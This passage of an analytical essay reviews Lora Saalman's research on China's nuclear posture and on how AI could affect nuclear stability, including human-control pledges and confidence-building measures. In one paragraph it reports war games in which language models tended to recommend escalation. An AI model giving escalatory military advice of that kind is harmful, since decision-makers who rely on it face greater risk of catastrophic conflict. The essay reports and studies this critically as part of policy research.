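The one-in-300 figure is less striking than it seems, because papers about neural networks and hypersonic vehicles will mostly be about how to fly them, while work on interception may appear under radar or missile defence, or stay secret. The comparison with the previous decade is reliable only if Saalman searched for the same things both times. The word "offensive" is also a problem, because the same research could serve retaliation. A country that fears a first strike needs missiles that can get through the attacker's defences.

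Saalman seems to have misunderstood one piece of her evidence. As evidence that the Chinese vehicles were more than regional weapons, she noted that some papers focused on "global approximation" capabilities. In work on neural networks, this phrase normally means the ability to approximate a function over its whole range of inputs, and has nothing to do with reaching targets around the world.

A better source is a 2018 article by five Chinese researchers, who stated that the vehicles were meant to overcome layered defences around targets such as aircraft carrier groups and strategic command centres. This supports Saalman's view that the aim was to penetrate defences, but a carrier group is also an obvious target for a conventional missile.

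### Capabilities and no first use

In all her studies, Saalman assumes that weapons reveal a country's intentions better than its doctrine does. In the EastWest Institute extract from her 2018 interview, she said capabilities become "the ultimate arbiter of intent" because official documents fall behind the technology. She thought Chinese experts had been discussing no first use among themselves for nearly a decade, despite official denials, and that it would be unwise to assume the policy could never change. She pointed to China's missile submarines, long-range bombers, and missiles with several warheads that can each hit a different target.

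These weapons make a first strike more feasible than it was when China had a few hundred warheads or fewer, but they don't show that China wants to carry one out. Submarines are hard to find, so they are well suited to retaliation, and putting several warheads on one missile can help the missiles that survive an attack get past missile defences. A country that meant to keep its promise not to strike first, but doubted that its arsenal would survive an attack, might build much the same weapons.

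The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), from a centre at a US nuclear weapons laboratory, is more cautious. It concludes that China may have abandoned no first use, as some US officials assume, but that this is not necessarily the most likely explanation of its build-up. China restated the policy in two white papers in 2025, as Saalman (2026) notes in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*. Those restatements don't refute her, since she had written in 2014 that China's posture might change "whether declared or not", but that claim also makes her doubts hard to test. Her narrower advice not to treat the pledge as permanent is easier to defend.

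China could also break the pledge by mistake. If it adopts launch on warning and a false alarm convinces its leaders that American missiles are on the way, they could use nuclear weapons first while believing they were retaliating.

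## What has she done at SIPRI on artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons?

Since 2018, much of Saalman's research at SIPRI has dealt with how AI could affect the risk of nuclear war. This work began with a two-year project, funded by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, on machine learning (software that finds patterns in data) and autonomy (a machine's ability to carry out tasks without human input). The researchers wanted to know whether nuclear-armed countries would start an arms race in these technologies, and how that would affect strategic stability.

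### The Beijing workshop

On 6–7 September 2018, SIPRI and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank in Beijing, held a workshop for experts from China, Japan and South Korea, along with others from India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The participants listened to panels and played out scenarios in small groups in which military AI created risks. A year later Saalman published a volume of essays by 13 experts, ten of whom had attended the workshop. Five of the authors were Chinese, and she was the only American.

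The authors often described AI as an equalizer for weaker countries. A country with poor early-warning systems could use it to recognize an attack sooner, and one with a small arsenal could use long-endurance drones to watch its rival or carry nuclear weapons. But some of the experts thought AI would help the strongest countries most and might tempt them to try a disarming first strike. Saalman called this a "paradox of perceptions" and did not try to settle which side was right.

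AI might also help both to expose nuclear forces and to hide them. Li Xiang, an engineer at the China Shipbuilding Information Center, worried that American software could work out the routes and launch sites of China's mobile missiles from how China moves them. China relies on an attacker being unsure that it has found all the missiles. But machine learning could also help a country predict when satellites and drones are watching, or confuse them.

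One Chinese participant feared that AI would turn China's second strike into a "third strike", in which China might suffer several attacks in a row and have nothing left to retaliate with. The same expert said that China still held to no first use, but that in such a case it would have to take countermeasures in advance. Saalman does not report whether the speaker meant harmless measures, such as building better shelters for missiles, or dangerous ones, such as preparing to launch on warning.

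Another Chinese expert called the automation of nuclear response a "fact, rather than a guess", because Russia and the United States were no longer merely considering launch on warning. This confuses automation with launch on warning, which a president can order without any automation. The two are connected because, if weapons get faster, commanders have less time and may feel they have to hand more of the work to machines, a problem the volume calls "strategic time pressure".

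Russian and American participants pointed out that AI could also give leaders more time. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and analysts need 10 minutes to confirm the attack, leaders have 20 minutes to decide. Software that confirms it in two minutes would give them 28. The gain disappears if the other side uses AI to attack faster, or if leaders trust the software so much that they stop using the extra time to check it.

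Saalman wrote one of the chapters about China's unmanned vehicles, using 400 newly collected Chinese technical texts. She argued that swarms of cheap drones could partly make up for China's smaller nuclear arsenal, for example by tracking American ships and submarines and perhaps intercepting them. The United States was then planning to put low-yield nuclear missiles on submarines. If a Chinese drone hit one of these submarines, the crew might not know whether it was an accident or the start of an attack on American nuclear forces. She acknowledged that underwater swarms were still largely hypothetical.

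The volume's proposals for reducing these risks are fairly tentative. Nishida Michiru, a Japanese disarmament official, argued that arms control works only if governments can define what they are limiting and check that others comply. This is very difficult for AI, because much of the software has both civilian and military uses. He saw more promise in rules about behaviour, such as a ban on hacking AI-based early-warning systems. Technical experts at the workshop suggested designing military systems so that no part could exceed its authority.

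Participants also disagreed about where to negotiate. Some Chinese experts suggested the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation or the BRICS group, which both include China and Russia but not the United States. American participants doubted that either could overcome its bloc politics. Saalman proposed a matrix comparing each country's fears, alliances and geography with the AI technologies it was developing.

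### An enabler of existing dangers

The project ended with a report by Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020), *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*. They drew on workshops and other events in Stockholm, Beijing, Colombo, New York, Geneva and Seoul, and covered every nuclear-armed country except Israel.

Boulanin and colleagues found it "hard to imagine" that AI alone could trigger the use of nuclear weapons. They thought political tension, lack of communication and unclear signals would matter at least as much, and they expected militaries to add AI to nuclear forces slowly. Saalman had taken a similar view in the 2019 volume, where she called AI "only an enabler" of weapons and systems that often already existed.

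This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a country that sees a rival investing heavily in software to find missiles may build more missiles or put them on higher alert, even if the software later fails. The report itself makes this point. Its judgement about triggers also dates from before militaries had access to today's large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

In her February 2026 survey, Saalman describes how Chinese military researchers connected an experimental system to commercial chatbots to teach it about unpredictable human enemies. She also cites war games outside China in which language models tended to escalate. One suggested reason is that their training text contains more about how conflicts escalate than how they calm down. If a model only gives advice, a person must still act on that advice, so these findings do not overturn her view of AI as an enabler,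 but they make bad advice a more serious danger.

SIPRI's author notes list Saalman as an associate senior fellow in October 2019, a senior researcher from about 2022 to 2024, and an associate senior fellow again in October 2025 and February 2026. As a senior researcher, she published with SIPRI colleagues on naval incidents and cyber risks. *China Daily* still used that title in September 2025, though it may recently have gone out of date. The February 2026 note also lists her as a member of the Committee on International Security and Arms Control, the National Academies group that talks to foreign experts. The October 2025 note does not, so she may have joined in between, or SIPRI may have left it out.

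### Three ways AI could cause instability

Saalman's more recent views appear partly in a report by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*. She was one of four authors, so not every argument in it is necessarily hers. The report describes three ways AI could undermine strategic stability.

One is through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn leaders of an attack and carry out their orders. AI could sort sensor data, help choose targets or suggest options to a leader. But there have been very few nuclear crises, so there is little data to train it on. Its operators may not be able to see why it produced a result, and an enemy could corrupt its training data. People under pressure may also accept its output without checking it, a tendency called automation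 bias.

A country may also come to doubt its ability to carry out a second strike, as the Chinese experts did in Beijing, and so prepare to launch on warning. Su and colleagues quote a retired Chinese missile officer who said in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons landed. But they acknowledge that nobody has yet directly linked AI to any country's efforts to launch on warning, so this part of the argument is mostly a forecast.

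The remaining danger comes from conventional weapons that use AI. Ukraine's AI-guided drones damaged Russian early-warning radars and nuclear-capable bombers in 2024 and 2025. A country does not need nuclear weapons to carry out such attacks, and the country attacked may not be sure whether they are meant to weaken its nuclear forces. Russia, France, North Korea and the United States have mentioned some non-nuclear threats in their nuclear policies.

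Su and colleagues give an example from the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which reportedly used AI for guidance, at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong reason to use AI to react faster.

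It is not clear that AI contributed much to this danger. The missile's speed, the short distance and the choice of target would have been just as frightening with older guidance. AI would not solve Pakistan's problem either. Software may identify a missile and predict where it will land within seconds, but it cannot tell from the flight path what kind of warhead it carries.

### What does human control cover?

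Governments have mostly responded to these risks by promising human control, meaning that people, not machines, decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this principle in November 2024. However, governments have not agreed on which steps leading up to that decision people must also control.

Suppose software reports 50 incoming missiles and recommends retaliation, and a president with six minutes to decide agrees. This would satisfy the Biden–Xi wording because the president made the decision. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States went further, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. Under this wording, people should also have been involved in producing the warning, but it doesn't settle whether an officer glancing at a screen for ten seconds is enough involvement.

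The usual terms for human control do not help much. A human "in the loop" normally has to approve an action before the machine takes it, while a human "on the loop" supervises and can step in. The United States avoids both phrases for conventional weapons and asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on that policy, has argued that "loop" wrongly suggests someone watches a weapon from launch to impact. Saalman points out that the conventional and nuclear standards are hard to keep separate when the same missile or aircraft can carry either kind of warhead.

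Russia has left open the possibility of AI replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commander of its land-based nuclear missiles said in 2024 that this was "currently impractical" because his forces had not fully studied the technology. His objection is based on the state of the technology, so it could change as AI improves.

Su and colleagues conclude that promises of human control may not protect anyone without working definitions, technical benchmarks and ways to hold people accountable. They also report that officials of countries without nuclear weapons feared the principle of human control would make it seem legitimate for humans to use these weapons. The United States left the principle out of its 2023 declaration on military AI when it was seeking other countries' support.

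Even a vague promise makes a fully automatic launch system harder to defend in public and gives diplomats a starting point. But it does little to reduce automation bias, which can affect a decision even when a human makes it.

### Postures, norms and systems

Saalman's February 2026 survey is the fullest recent statement of her own views. It compares China, India and the United States on postures (national policies), norms (shared rules of conduct) and systems (weapons and equipment).

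The headings are useful because a country can be clear under one and evasive under another. China agreed with the United States on human control of nuclear decisions, but it has not endorsed the declarations from the international summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, one of which includes the same principle. India published an outline of its nuclear command in 2003, which says that only a political council under the prime minister can authorize nuclear use, but its official papers on military AI hardly mention nuclear weapons.

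Saalman writes that Indian envoys to the United Nations have refused to discuss the subject with her. The interviews she cites for this date from 2018, so they are weak evidence of what Indian diplomats would say now. In a 2025 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, India called human judgement and oversight essential, but it wanted broad exemptions from any agreement, covering uncrewed vehicles and weapons already in use with a human in or on the loop.

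Saalman's analysis of China focuses on a change of wording. In December 2021, China told the United Nations that "relevant weapon systems" must be under human control, without specifying which ones. The 2024 statement with Biden was explicitly about nuclear weapons, but China returned to "relevant weapons systems" in a white paper on arms control in November 2025. Saalman concludes that China's position is still unclear and may change.

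A more innocent explanation is that China may simply have reused its standard phrase, since the 2021 and 2025 documents discuss military AI in general. Nuclear weapons could well count as "relevant". Saalman reports no sign that China has withdrawn the 2024 statement. Still, a white paper on arms control was an obvious place to repeat the nuclear pledge, and China chose not to. I think China missed a chance to clarify its policy, but the omission doesn't prove that it has retreated from the pledge.

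American policy is also less certain than it was. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety in January 2025, and his administration did not publish a nuclear posture review that year. But nobody has explicitly cancelled the 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop, and the general in charge of US nuclear forces repeated it to the Senate in March 2025.

### Comparing what AI does

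Because official policies are vague or missing, Saalman suggests comparing how each country's forces use AI, such as to guide missiles, analyse images or predict equipment failures. Technical, media and industry reports describe these uses for all three countries, whereas only the United States publishes much about its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Once diplomats know where a country may be using AI, they can ask where a person is supposed to check it.

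Image analysis is one example of how this could work. According to the survey, China put AI on its Jilin-1 satellite in 2022 and identified small objects with 95% precision. India's nuclear-capable Rafale fighters have equipment that processes images up to 100 times faster than earlier models. The US Air Force has announced plans to fit B-52 bombers with sensor pods that use AI.

If "precision" has its usual technical meaning, about ten of every 200 objects that the Chinese software labels as missile launchers would be something else. The figure also doesn't measure how many real launchers the software missed. Whether an analyst checks such labels before they reach a commander is a more practical question than whether a country believes in human control, and officials from each country could discuss it without revealing who can order a nuclear launch.

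The evidence for the example is weaker than the comparison suggests. The satellite claim comes from a single news article published in April 2022. Saalman cites the same article for two later events, a Chinese satellite tracking an American aircraft carrier in May 2022 and pictures of a US naval base emerging in May 2024. The 2025 joint report also cites it for the naval base pictures. Both events may be real, but readers cannot confirm them from an article that predates them.

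The evidence on the Indian aircraft has a similar problem. Saalman writes that France delivered this version of the Rafale between 2016 and 2022, but the trade article she cites on the AI upgrade dates from November 2024. India may have since bought the upgrade, or it may not have it. She also suggests that India's older Mirage jets may contain AI because France has upgraded its own, which is little more than a guess. For the B-52 she cites the US Air Force itself, but only for an announced plan, which does not show that the equipment is in service.

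The survey's summary also makes Saalman's findings look much stronger than they do in the main text. According to the summary, China "has integrated" AI-related functions into the DF-26 missile and the H-20 bomber. In the main text, AI "would" improve the missile's ability to hit moving ships, and the bomber "may have" some AI.

Some of her stronger evidence comes from a study of Chinese military contracts from 2020, including orders for satellite image analysis and software to control groups of drones. The contracts show that the military was willing to pay for these technologies, but not that they work or have a nuclear role.

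The comparison also needs more work. Saalman sorts the systems under different headings for each country, and autonomy is the only function in the headings for all three. For example, missile guidance has its own heading for China, and maintenance has one for the United States. These differences may partly reflect what each country publishes, and they could make China look more focused on attack than it is. Her approach would be much more useful with a common list of functions and a separate column for the quality of the evidence.

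### Confidence-building measures

Saalman intends the survey as a basis for confidence-building measures, which are steps short of a treaty that make countries less likely to misread each other. Su and colleagues propose several, including hotlines for incidents that involve AI and declarations by each country on how it uses AI in its nuclear forces. They also suggest rules for encounters between military systems, modelled on a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to prevent incidents at sea.

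They consider hotlines particularly relevant to India and Pakistan. Saalman raised a related concern at the Xiangshan Forum in 2025, that AI and cyberattacks leave less time for communication. But a phone call would not help in the 30 to 45 seconds that Pakistan reportedly had. A hotline would be more useful earlier, to warn the other side of an exercise, or afterwards, to explain a drone that had crossed the border by mistake.

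The most ambitious proposal is an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues think no country has such a weapon in operation yet, which should make a ban easier to accept now than later. Russia would probably object, since it is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Su and colleagues also suggest that the ban might have to cover any autonomous system able to carry a nuclear warhead, so that governments could not evade it by calling their drones conventional. But this would affect many more weapons, and inspectors would have to establish both what a drone could carry and how much it could do without a human.
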